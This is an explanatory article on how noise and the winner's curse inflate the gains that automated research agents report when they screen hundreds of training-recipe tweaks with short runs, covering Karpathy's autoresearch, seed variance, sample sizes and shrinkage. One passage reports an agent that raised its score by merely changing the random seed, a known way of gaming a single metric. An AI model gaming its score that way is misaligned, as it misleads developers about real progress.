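# The winner's curse when automated researchers screen thousands of training changes

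## How an automated researcher screens changes to a training recipe

The winner's curse is an upward bias that arises when someone measures many things, each with some error, and picks the one with the best result. That result is usually due partly to real quality and partly to luck, so the measured value tends to exceed the true value. The effect is already well known in other fields. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) connects it to animal breeding, decision analysis and the tests that websites run on their visitors.

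The winner's curse has become relevant to AI research because AI agents (language models that can edit files and run programs by themselves) now do part of the trial and error that developers use to improve model training. An agent changes one thing, trains a small model for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the score improved. It can test several hundred changes over a weekend. Short training runs give noisy scores, so an agent that keeps the best-scoring changes out of several hundred will probably keep some that do nothing and others that help less than their scores suggest.

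### Recipes, scores and seeds

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The training recipe is the set of choices a developer makes about this process, including the layout of the network, the rule for updating the weights (the optimizer), the size of each update (the learning rate), and the text used. The recipe is written as a computer program, and a training change, or tweak, is an edit to that program. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) lists some of the edits that one automated loop accepted. At iteration 14, the agent raised an optimizer constant from 0.95 to 0.97. At iteration 27, it replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, another standard method of rescaling the signals inside the network.

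To find out whether a tweak helped, the developer tests the trained model on text that was not in its training data. The validation loss measures how badly the model predicts that text, so lower is better. A common unit is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text (about one letter of English) using the model's predictions. Unlike loss per fragment, this unit allows a fair comparison between models that split text into fragments differently.

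Two runs of the same recipe end at different losses because training starts from random weights and takes the text in a shuffled order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the obvious check of training one recipe several times and varying only the seed. The resulting spread in loss comes from "doing nothing at all", and any claimed improvement has to be large relative to this spread.

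### One cycle of the loop

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, a small open-source program released in March 2026, made the method widely known. It has three main files. The first holds the data preparation and scoring code, which the agent may not change. The second holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain instructions that a human writes before leaving the agent to run overnight.

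In each cycle, the agent edits the training file and starts a training run on a single graphics processor (GPU). The run lasts exactly five minutes, whatever the edit was. The scoring code then prints one number, the validation loss in bits per byte. If the loss is lower than that of the incumbent, the best recipe so far, the agent keeps the edit and the edited recipe becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise, the agent restores the old file. It runs about 12 of these experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

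In the version of the task that *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives to its agents, runs that crash, run out of memory or exceed the time limit count as failures unless the agent can quickly fix an obvious bug. Because the time budget is fixed at five minutes, a change that makes each training step more useful but slower must make up for the lost steps within that time, and whether it does may depend on the machine.

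Hu and Tang call the decision at the end of the cycle keep-if-better, and they note that many other systems use the same rule, including programs that rewrite a language model's instructions and programs that search for better algorithms. In its plain form, the rule requires no minimum margin and no second run, so a change enters the recipe however small its measured improvement.

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the project for training small chat models from which he derived autoresearch, recommends much the same routine to human researchers. They change something in the code, train a 12-layer model for about five minutes, and see if the change helped. Such a run is a proxy run, a short stand-in for the long run that the developer cares about. *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, by the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), reports that some critics also objected that autoresearch rediscovered part of AutoML,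 the older practice of letting a program search for good model designs. Karpathy replied that older systems were far weaker, since his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. The dispute matters little for the winner's curse, because the bias enters when the loop compares two scores, however the change was proposed.

### 700 tweaks and 20 keeps

VentureBeat reported that Karpathy's agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or just under 3%. He then left an agent to work on a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the loss.

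Karpathy stacked these 20 on a larger model and measured "Time to GPT-2", the time a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a benchmark average called CORE. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The earlier figure was already hard to beat, because successive entries on the *nanochat* leaderboard had brought the time down from 3.04 hours since January. Apidog, a software vendor and not an ideal source, lists a later entry of 1.65 hours and also credits it to autoresearch.

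The 11% gain in the final test is fairly good evidence that the 20 changes, taken together, contain real improvements, because a lucky seed in a five-minute run can't speed up a two-hour run of a model of a different size. The final test also used a different measure, since the agent had selected changes on validation loss and the leaderboard ranks by CORE.

The stacked time is much weaker evidence about any one change than about the whole set. Twelve good tweaks and eight useless ones could produce the same total, and so could five strong ones with a few that do slight harm. VentureBeat wrote that the roughly 20 improvements were additive and "transferred perfectly to larger models". That may be true, but one stacked time can't show it. Someone would have to add or remove the changes one at a time, over several seeds. The size of the gain is also slightly uncertain. CORE is a noisy score,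 and the 2.02-hour entry cleared the GPT-2 mark by only 0.0006 (0.2571 against 0.2565), so another seed might have needed slightly more or less time. The test also leaves out the 680 or so changes that the loop discarded, some of which may have been good ideas with an unlucky run.

Other evidence from the same weeks suggests that not every kept change was sound. The newsletter writer adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, reports that some gains from one session failed to replicate in the next, and quotes Karpathy's comment, "These things are fragile." In a thread started by the user simonpure on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter noticed that the last "Kept Improvement" on the project's published chart was "random seed 42 -> 137". The agent had changed only the seed, and the loop kept the edit because the loss came out lower. The recipe was no better than before, and the benefit of the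 new seed would most likely vanish with the next substantial edit. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes changing seeds as a known way for loops with a single score to raise that score without improving the underlying capability.

In the same thread, Karpathy acknowledged that many of the accepted changes seemed to be adjustments of existing settings. He saw an advantage in an agent's ability to find a good value step by step, where older methods try a whole grid at once. This saves computing time, but each step is another noisy run, so an agent that tries six learning rates has six chances to get a good result by luck.

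### A larger system

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran the same kind of loop with several agents at once, each responsible for one part of the recipe and all reading a shared log of earlier results. Their main runs contain 1,197 trials on three tasks:

- Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest in training a language model that must fit into 16 megabytes: 900 trials, and a validation loss 0.81% lower at the end.
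- The 12-layer nanochat model: 200 trials, and a CORE score 38.7% higher.
- A speed contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, in which the model must still reach 96% accuracy: 97 trials, and 4.59% less training time.

The loops kept 45 changes, just under 4% of the trials, while Karpathy's two-day run kept about 3%. Another 592 trials ran properly but brought no improvement, and the remaining 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. On Parameter Golf, ten agents in parallel ran 18 trials an hour, compared with just over two for a single agent.

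The three tasks differ in how reliable a keep is. For CIFAR-10, Ning and colleagues timed the starting recipe over ten seeds. For nanochat they measured it once, so the 38.7% gain includes any luck in that run, although a gain that large is unlikely to be mostly luck. The Parameter Golf log contains much smaller improvements. On the way to the final recipe, the loss fell from 1.072251 at trial 596 to 1.072246 at trial 746, a difference of five millionths of a bit per byte. Whether a drop that small is a real improvement depends on how much the loss varies when only the seed changes.

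### The terms, in one unit

A gain of 0.01 bits per byte may be large in one project and negligible in another, so it helps to count in units of noise. Let one unit be the standard deviation of a single run's score across seeds, in other words the typical distance between one run's score and the average score of its recipe. Let a positive number mean an improvement. And suppose that the developer has run the baseline, the starting recipe, so many times that the error in its average is negligible. Then if an agent tests a tweak with a single run,

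measured effect = true effect + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | The average gain that a change would show over endless repeats | A new learning rate gains 0.5 units on average over all seeds |
| Measured effect | The gain in the runs that someone actually made | The one run with that learning rate lands 1.7 units above the baseline: 0.5 real, 1.2 luck |
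| Null change | A change whose true effect is zero | The agent replaces seed 42 with seed 137 |
| False positive | An accepted change that brings no real improvement | The loop keeps the new seed |
| Selection set | The data whose scores decide what stays | The validation text on which autoresearch scores every run |
| Held-out set | Data that play no part in any choice | The 600 test items that Hu and Tang shut out of their loops' decisions |

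The last two rows matter because a run can score well by luck in two ways. Its seed may have been favorable, or the model may happen to suit the particular validation text. Rerunning with new seeds reveals the first kind of luck but not the second if the validation text stays the same. Autoresearch scores every run on the same text, so the loop has no text other than the selection set on which to check a result.

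### Two errors

Against the well-measured baseline of the example, the keep-if-better rule accepts a null change half the time after a single run. A real loop accepts fewer, because after a lucky acceptance the next change has to beat the lucky score. If all 700 of Karpathy's changes had been null, and the starting score had also come from one run, the loop would have kept about six of them. (The first change has one chance in two of being the best score so far, the second one in three, and so on, and these chances add up to about six.) Karpathy's agent found about 20, so luck alone is a poor explanation of that run, but the count doesn't show which of the 20 were accepted by luck. Requiring a minimum margin reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate, from 693 runs of unchanged code on a similar benchmark, that a one-seed check with such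 a margin would still credit about one useless change in seven.

The other error is to overestimate changes that do work. Suppose that two tweaks both show a measured effect of 2 units, but their true effects are 0 and 1. They look identical in the log. The first is a false positive, and the developer would be better off without it. The second is worth adopting, but a developer who plans on a gain of 2 units will get half of that, and may have passed over a change with a measured effect of 1.5 that was actually better.

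Raising the acceptance threshold lets through fewer null changes but increases the overestimate for real improvements that pass. With bell-shaped noise, requiring a measured effect of at least 2 units reduces the acceptance rate for null changes from 50% under plain keep-if-better to about 2%. A change with a true effect of 1 unit then passes only if noise adds at least 1 unit. When it passes, its measured effect exceeds the true one by 1.5 units on average, compared with 0.3 under keep-if-better.

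## How much results vary when nothing has changed

The unit of noise is one standard deviation of a single run's score across seeds, usually written σ (sigma). Published estimates of σ vary widely because it depends on the model, the length of the run, the kind of score, and which random choices differ between runs.

### Where the noise comes from

Models trained from different random starting weights may be about equally good but make different mistakes. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, removes much of this randomness because the starting weights come from that model. Some randomness remains with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, because some of those matrices start out random.

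Training on the same documents in a different order produces a different model, because each update depends on the weights left by earlier updates. In a short run, the order also determines which documents the model trains on. The five-minute runs in *Who Moved the Frontier?* used only a few of the 827 blocks of text in the training set, so a new order gave the model different text.

GPU arithmetic also adds noise. Computers round after every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and for some operations the order in which it combines the partial sums changes from run to run. Two runs with the same seed can then differ in the last digit after one step, and further training can enlarge the difference until it shows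 in the loss. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training somewhat. Reruns with different seeds include this noise, but isolating it would require repeating one run with every seed held fixed.

The remaining source is the test. A benchmark holds a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally good questions might have suited the model better or worse. If a model answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the standard deviation over many such sets of questions) is

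standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model answers 50% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.25/500) = 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The error is smaller when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. At 90% accuracy, it is 1.3 points with the same 500 questions.

### Validation loss and benchmark accuracy

If a developer averages a score over k seeds and n test items, the variance of the result is roughly

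seed variance/k + item variance/n.

More test items therefore do nothing about seed noise, and more seeds do nothing about item noise.

For validation loss on a large text set, the item error is usually small because the set contains so many bytes. Suppose the loss on a single byte has a standard deviation of 2 bits and the validation text has 20 million bytes. If the bytes were independent, the standard error would be 2/√20,000,000, or about 0.0004 bits per byte. Neighboring bytes are not independent, but even if the text were equivalent to only 200,000 independent bytes, the standard error would be about 0.004. By comparison, the small model in *Who Moved the Frontier?* varied by about 0.014 from seed to seed. Two recipes scored on the same text also share most of the item error, since an unusually hard document raises the loss of both.

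If seed noise is 1 point and accuracy is near 50%, item noise is larger than seed noise on any benchmark with fewer than 2,500 questions. For example, *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI agents operate a computer, reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 tasks, with only the task seed changed. The score averaged 90.82%, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points. For 50 tasks at that accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of about 4.1 points, though some tasks award partial credit, so this is only an approximation. The score varied little between runs because most tasks ended the same way each time. The agent received full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks and never on six others. Someone who looked only at these five runs would be too confident about how the agent would do on 50 other tasks.

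Nobody retrained the model between those runs, so the 1.79 points exclude variation from initial weights and data order. When developers do retrain, the seed can be the main source of variation, even on a benchmark. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, with identical data and settings. The seed set the random initial values in the LoRA matrices and the order of the data. On a test of 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

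Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe this seed noise as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the seed noise is closer to two and a half times as large. But the seed noise is estimated from only three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 16.

Two of the three scores are nearly equal and the third is far lower, which doesn't look like a bell curve and suggests that training occasionally goes wrong in some specific way. The low-scoring model did much worse on logic questions (35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0), and it left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, against 10% and 3%. Other measures hardly varied. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. So training runs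 that are too noisy for one measure can be adequate for another.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions they had already written down, because every accuracy difference they had found between datasets and recipes was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between their best and worst seeds. They kept one conclusion, a difference of 6.9 points, because it held across 15 separately trained models.

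### Reruns of an autoresearch recipe

The closest evidence on Karpathy's kind of loop comes from *Who Moved the Frontier?*, for which Luca Zanolini and Duc Le used a Mac mini to run a version of autoresearch adapted for Apple computers. They tested three changes: halving the batch (the amount of text per update), doubling one learning rate, and halving the depth setting, which also made the network narrower. They trained all eight combinations with three seeds each, plus two extra seeds for the unchanged recipe, for a total of 26 five-minute runs.

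The pooled standard deviation was 0.038 bits per byte. Halving the depth gained 0.353, about nine standard deviations, and halving the batch gained 0.121, about three. The new learning rate did 0.002 worse, with a 95% interval for the gain from −0.017 to +0.013. It may have had no benefit, or it may have gained 0.01, which would be a respectable result for an automated loop.

These numbers probably don't carry over directly to faster machines. In five minutes the Mac mini made only 20 updates to the unchanged model, which had 50 million parameters, and nobody has checked whether longer training on the same setup is less noisy. The seeds changed only the initial weights, while the data order stayed fixed. Zanolini and Le later ran the unchanged recipe 20 times with only the initial weights changed, which gave a standard deviation of 0.0140, and 20 times with the data order varied, which gave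 0.0185. The difference may be chance, because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.83 to 2.10 and the runs with varied order came from a later session.

The pooled figure also averages over large differences between recipes. In a follow-up with ten seeds per recipe, the standard deviation was 0.0111 for the unchanged recipe, 0.0348 with a smaller batch, 0.0449 with a smaller depth, and 0.1119 with both changes. Changing a recipe can thus make training ten times noisier, and a developer who has measured σ only on the baseline will miss the increase.

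Zanolini and Le then tested a change that could have no effect on training, renaming a variable from t_start to t_begin in three lines of code. They trained the renamed version 20 times and compared each run with a run of the original. The renamed version beat the original in 8 comparisons, an acceptance rate of 40%. The 95% interval is 19% to 64%, which includes the 50% expected for a change with no effect. In those eight comparisons, the loss appeared to improve by about 0.011 bits per byte on average. When they averaged three runs on each side and required a gain of at least 0.031, the rename failed in all six comparisons.

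A margin helps less without averaging over seeds. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites the estimate that one useless change in seven is accepted. That estimate comes from Mengye Ren's *Outerloop* (November 2026) and concerns a benchmark modelled on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT model as quickly as possible. The check used one seed and required a saving of at least 64 training steps. If the noise is normally distributed, a false-acceptance rate of one in seven means that the margin is about 1.07 standard deviations of the comparison, so one standard deviation is about 60 steps. The margin would have to rise to about 100 steps to reduce the rate to one in twenty. Ren had 693 runs of unchanged code, so an estimate of σ from them should be accurate to about 5%, far better than an estimate from three or ten seeds.

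Some projects already allow for this noise. *Prime Agent* (2026), which tested AI agents on the speedrun, reports that each record is verified by averaging eight runs with different seeds, which reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 2.8. The automated loop in *MLE Agents* (2026) trained a "variance probe" alongside seven candidate changes in every iteration.

Training a larger model repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so *Signal and Noise*, an August 2025 paper from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), measures variation within a single run instead. It calculates the standard deviation of scores across the run's last checkpoints (copies of the model saved near the end of training), using the last 30 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper reports that this measure was highly correlated with the variation between seeds. The measure is therefore a reasonable way to tell which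 benchmarks are noisier, but it isn't an estimate of σ, because two correlated quantities can still differ in size and checkpoints from one run share the same initial weights and data order.

Ai2 found very little noise on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and much more on MBPP, a set of programming problems. But when Ai2 compared 25 models with a billion parameters each, their HellaSwag scores were too close together to tell good from bad. Ai2 therefore divides the signal, defined as the largest difference between any two models of the same size, by the noise. In the knowledge test MMLU, 16 of the 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test. The formula for item sampling assumes that all questions are equally informative, so by that formula leaving some out would never help.

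### Comparing two recipes on the same seeds

A developer who compares two recipes can give both of them the same seed. As far as the recipes allow, both runs then start from the same weights and read the text in the same order, so a lucky draw may help both. If each run has variance σ², and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores of paired runs, the variance of the difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

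With ρ = 0, the variance of the difference is 2σ², the same as with separate seeds. It falls to σ² with ρ = 0.5 and to 0.2σ² with ρ = 0.9. If ρ is negative, pairing makes the comparison noisier.

Sharing seeds takes no extra compute, but ρ can easily be close to zero. A seed produces a stream of random numbers, and a change to the network's shape puts those numbers in different places, so the two models no longer start from the same weights. A change that uses one extra random number early in the program can shift all the later ones. Under a fixed time limit, a faster recipe also trains on more text than the one it is compared with. Even when two runs start identically, small differences can grow during training until the final scores are barely correlated.

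Pairing also helps little when one recipe is much noisier than the other. In their follow-up, Zanolini and Le ran all four recipes on the same ten seeds, 40 runs in all, to test whether the smaller batch and the smaller depth together gained more than the sum of their separate gains. The estimated extra gain was 0.071 bits per byte, with a standard error of 0.0372. Four independent sets of seeds with the same noise levels would have given a standard error of 0.0398, so pairing reduced it by only about 7%. Most of the noise came from the recipe with both changes, and the unchanged recipe varied too little to cancel it. Even if those two recipes had been perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of their difference would have been 0.1119 − 0.0111 = 0.1008, compared with 0.1124 for unrelated runs. In a plan written before the first run, Zanolini and Le had predicted that the 95% interval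 for the extra gain would exclude zero, but it ran from −0.014 to +0.155.

Using one seed for everything is a weaker form of pairing. Autoresearch used seed 42 until the agent replaced it with 137, so comparisons before the switch were paired, but each tweak had only one pair of runs. A tweak may do well on seed 42 and badly on most others, and the only way to find out is to run more seeds.

Recipes can also share test questions, and in nearly every loop they do, because the selection set stays the same. The item error of the difference then depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If two equally accurate models disagree in this way on 10% of 500 questions, the standard error of their difference is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. If each model had its own set of 500 questions and accuracy were near 50%, the standard error would be 3.2 points.

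### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that a developer trains the incumbent n times and the tweaked recipe n times, all on different seeds, and compares the two averages. Averaging n runs divides the variance by n, so the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of

s = σ√(2/n).

The developer wants to accept a null change at most 5% of the time. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the measured gain has to exceed 1.645s. The developer also wants an 80% chance of accepting a tweak whose true effect is δ (delta). On a bell curve, 80% of results lie above the point 0.842 standard deviations below the mean, so δ has to be 0.842s higher than the threshold. Together these give

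δ = (1.645 + 0.842)σ√(2/n),

and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.487² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 12.4(σ/δ)².

The answer depends on the square of σ/δ, so an effect half as large needs four times as many runs.

| True effect δ | Runs per side, separate seeds | Runs per side, shared seeds with ρ = 0.5 | Total time with separate seeds, at five minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 2 | 40 minutes |
| σ | 13 | 7 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
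| σ/2 | 50 | 25 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| σ/4 | 198 | 99 | 33 hours |
| σ/10 | 1,237 | 619 | 206 hours |

Testing one tweak with a true effect of half of σ therefore takes about 100 runs, or one night of autoresearch. In the same night, the loop instead tests 100 tweaks with one run each. When one run with a tweak is compared with one run without it, the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if it is about 3.5σ or more.

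If the developer has already measured the incumbent very precisely, only the tweak needs new runs, and 6.2(σ/δ)² are enough. A loop that keeps changing its incumbent saves fewer runs this way, because each accepted tweak becomes a new incumbent that nobody has measured precisely.

The formula can also underestimate the number of runs needed. It treats σ as known, but a developer who estimates σ from the same few runs needs slightly more. It also assumes that the changed and unchanged recipes are equally noisy. For the smaller-depth recipe on the Mac mini, a plan based on the unchanged recipe's noise would have included about a ninth of the runs needed to detect a given effect, though this didn't matter because the actual effect was so large. A loop that tests hundreds of tweaks also needs a stricter threshold than 5%, which raises every number in the table.

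The biggest problem may be that σ itself is uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a stricter version of the calculation, with a two-sided 5% test and a 90% chance of detection, and found that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. Neither was feasible for them. Those numbers assume that σ is exactly the estimated 4.4 points. If σ were at the low end of its 95% interval, confirming the 6.3-point effect would take 3 seeds per recipe, and at the high end it would take about 400.

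## Why the best of many noisy results overstates its gain

A loop without enough compute to run each tweak 100 times runs each one once and keeps whichever scores best. The best score is then too high on average, even though no single score is biased. Suppose two tweaks do nothing, and noise independently makes each one score +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each tweak's score averages zero, but the better score is +1 in three cases out of four, so it averages +0.5.

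The bias is upward whatever the shape of the noise. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the highest score is, on average, at least as large as the highest of the average scores. The paper also relates the bias to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

### From oil leases to decision analysis

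Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first described the curse in 1971, according to Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988). They wanted to know why companies earned so little on Gulf of Mexico drilling rights bought through sealed bids. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every company, but each company has only its own experts' estimate of how much is there. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

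The bids differed enormously in a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The curse also gets worse with more bidders. The engineers said that a company should feel ill if it won a tract against 50 others.

It is less clear whether the oil companies lost money. Thaler cites one study of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, and another that found a profit under different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices. Even in the second study, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Thaler therefore distinguishes a strong version of the curse, in which the winner loses money, from a mild one, in which the winner gets less than it expected. The mild version applies to training changes.

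Harrison and March showed in 1984 that this disappointment occurs even without rivals, whenever someone chooses under great uncertainty or among many alternatives. They called it postdecision surprise. In Thaler's example, a university department that interviews more candidates will hire a better one, but that person is also more likely to fall short of the department's expectations.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named the effect in decision analysis and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. One of their examples has three options, with values measured in units of the noise in each estimate. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment, which is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, at 0.85 units when the three true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units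 apart. The original paper had given 0.22 and 0.00 for the last two because of a simulation error, so the curse shrinks more slowly as the true values move apart than they had first reported.

Bidders in an auction all estimate the same value, so their estimates differ only because of error, whereas training changes differ in quality, so a high score carries some information about which one is best. An agent running a screening loop also has every score in its log, while a bidder sees only its own estimate and has to guess how it compares with the others.

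The consequences differ too. An oil company that overestimates a tract may pay more than it is worth, and a company that bids cautiously may lose the tract to a rival that doesn't. A developer doesn't bid for tweaks, so a lucky score doesn't lead to overpaying. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else is known about the tweaks, the one with the best score is still the best choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of their value is too optimistic.

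Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, want to reserve the term for cases where bidders fail to allow for the bias and lose money as a result. They complain that many economists use it for the bias itself. Research on website tests and AI loops uses this looser meaning.

### The size of the bias

Suppose an agent tests K tweaks with one run each, against a baseline that the developer has measured very precisely. The tweaks' true effects have mean zero and standard deviation s. The noise has standard deviation e and is independent of the true effects.

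The variances of independent quantities add up, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of

√(s² + e²).

The reliability is the share of this variance that comes from the true effects:

r = s²/(s² + e²).

If the true effects and the noise both follow bell curves, r is also the fraction of a measured effect that is real, on average. When r is 0.2, tweaks that measure 3 units above the baseline are on average 0.6 units better, and the other 2.4 units are noise.

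The remaining quantity, κ(K) (kappa), is how far, on average, the best of K draws from a bell curve lies above the curve's mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. A common approximation, √(2 ln K), is poor for small K. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four draws, when the correct value is 1.03.

Putting these together gives

expected measured gain of the winner = κ(K) × √(s² + e²),

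expected true gain = r × κ(K) × √(s² + e²),

expected overstatement = (1 − r) × κ(K) × √(s² + e²).

Animal breeders have long used the second line, which they call the breeder's equation. If a breeder selects the heaviest animals as parents, their offspring exceed the average weight by only a fraction of the amount the parents did, because part of the parents' weight came from good feeding and other luck.

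Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 units, a value chosen only for illustration. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118 units, and the reliability is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

| Tweaks tested (K) | κ(K) | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 1.38 |
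| 100 | 2.51 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.31 | 0.86 | 3.45 |

A wider search finds better changes. The best of 10,000 tweaks has about two and a half times the true gain of the best of 10. But the measured gain is five times the true gain in every row, so the gap between them grows as the search widens. Going from 1,000 tweaks to 10,000 takes another 750 hours on one GPU at five minutes a run, and adds 0.68 units to the measured gain but only 0.14 units to the true gain.

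If the developer reruns the winner of the 1,000-tweak search with a new seed, it will score only 0.72 units above the baseline on average, because the new seed is unlikely to be as lucky. This is regression to the mean, and it happens even though the recipe hasn't changed. About a quarter of such reruns will score below the baseline. A score below the baseline would be weak evidence against the tweak, since under these assumptions about 95% of tweaks with a measured gain of 3.62 units have a true effect above zero. Some of the gains that adlrocha described as failing to replicate may have been real but small.

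### The baseline, the threshold and the average tweak

The table assumes that the developer knows the baseline's average score. If the baseline's score comes from a single run, and that run was one unit worse than average, every measured effect is one unit too high. The best of 1,000 tweaks then appears to gain 4.62 units. In the 10-tweak search, the overstatement rises from 1.38 units to 2.38, so about 42% of it comes from the baseline run. Testing more tweaks doesn't reduce this error, because every tweak is compared with the same run.

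An error in the baseline score shifts every comparison equally, so it changes how many tweaks pass but not which one ranks first. If the baseline score is one unit too low, a tweak with no real effect beats it 84% of the time instead of 50%. Averaging ten runs of the baseline would reduce its typical error from 1 unit to about 0.3. This would improve every comparison while adding little compute to a search of 1,000 runs.

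Second, a log of accepted changes leaves out those rejected because of unlucky noise. If an agent tests a single tweak and reports the result whatever it is, the result is unbiased. If the agent reports it only when the measured effect is above zero, the average reported gain in the worked example is 0.89 units, of which 0.18 are real. The bias is larger for harmful tweaks. A tweak that makes the model one unit worse passes 16% of the time. When it does, its average error is 1.53 units by Hu and Tang's formula, so the log shows an average gain of about half a unit.

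Statisticians call an exaggerated effect size a Type M (magnitude) error. If the noise is 1 unit and 5% of changes with no effect pass the threshold, a change with a true effect of 0.5 units passes 13% of the time. When it passes, its measured effect averages 2.1 units, more than four times the true effect. A change with a true effect of 2 units passes 64% of the time, and its measured effect then averages 1.3 times the true effect. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in online experiments at Meta's scale, where the bias rises with the noise and the selection threshold and falls as the true effect grows.

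Loops usually keep more than one change, and the exaggeration affects all of them. Suppose an agent tests 700 tweaks from the worked example against a fixed, well-measured baseline and keeps those with a measured effect of at least 2 units. About 26 will pass, with an average measured gain of 2.4 units and an average true gain of 0.5. If the effects add up, a developer who combines all 26 can expect a gain of about 13 units instead of the 63 in the log.

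In a keep-if-better loop such as autoresearch, much of this error cancels out when the gains are summed. Each logged gain is the new incumbent's score minus the old one's, so the gains add up to the last score minus the first. The total is therefore wrong only by the luck in the last score minus the luck in the first, however many changes the loop kept in between. Single gains can still be far off, and it is hard to tell from the total which changes produced it.

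The third assumption, that the average tweak does no harm, is optimistic for a recipe that people have already tuned. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) discuss companies that test new versions of a product against an optimized default, and expect most of the new versions to bring no improvement. If the average tweak in the worked example makes the model 0.5 units worse, the best of 1,000 has a measured gain of 3.12 units and a true gain of 0.22. If the average tweak makes the model a full unit worse, the winner has a measured gain of 2.62 units but actually makes the model 0.28 units worse. The overstatement is 2.90 units in both cases, the same as before, but the true gain is smaller.

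### Shrinking the winner's score

Since the bias has a formula, a developer can try to subtract it. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each measurement with a prior, a description of how large true effects usually are. They call this "disciplined skepticism". With bell curves, the method amounts to moving each measured effect toward the average of all tweaks:

estimated true effect = average effect + r × (measured effect − average effect).

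This is called shrinkage. With an average of zero and a reliability of 0.2, a measured gain of 3.62 units shrinks to 0.72, which matches the table. Under these assumptions, the estimate is correct on average even for the winner of a large search. The formula needs no correction for the number of tweaks, because the prior already accounts for how rare large effects are.

Shrinkage also gives developers a rule for accepting tweaks, since they can keep any tweak whose estimated true effect is positive. If the average tweak does no harm, any positive measured effect is enough, as in keep-if-better. If the average tweak has an effect of −0.5 units, the measured effect has to exceed 2 units. A developer with an untuned recipe can therefore use a lower threshold than one whose recipe has already gone through several rounds of search.

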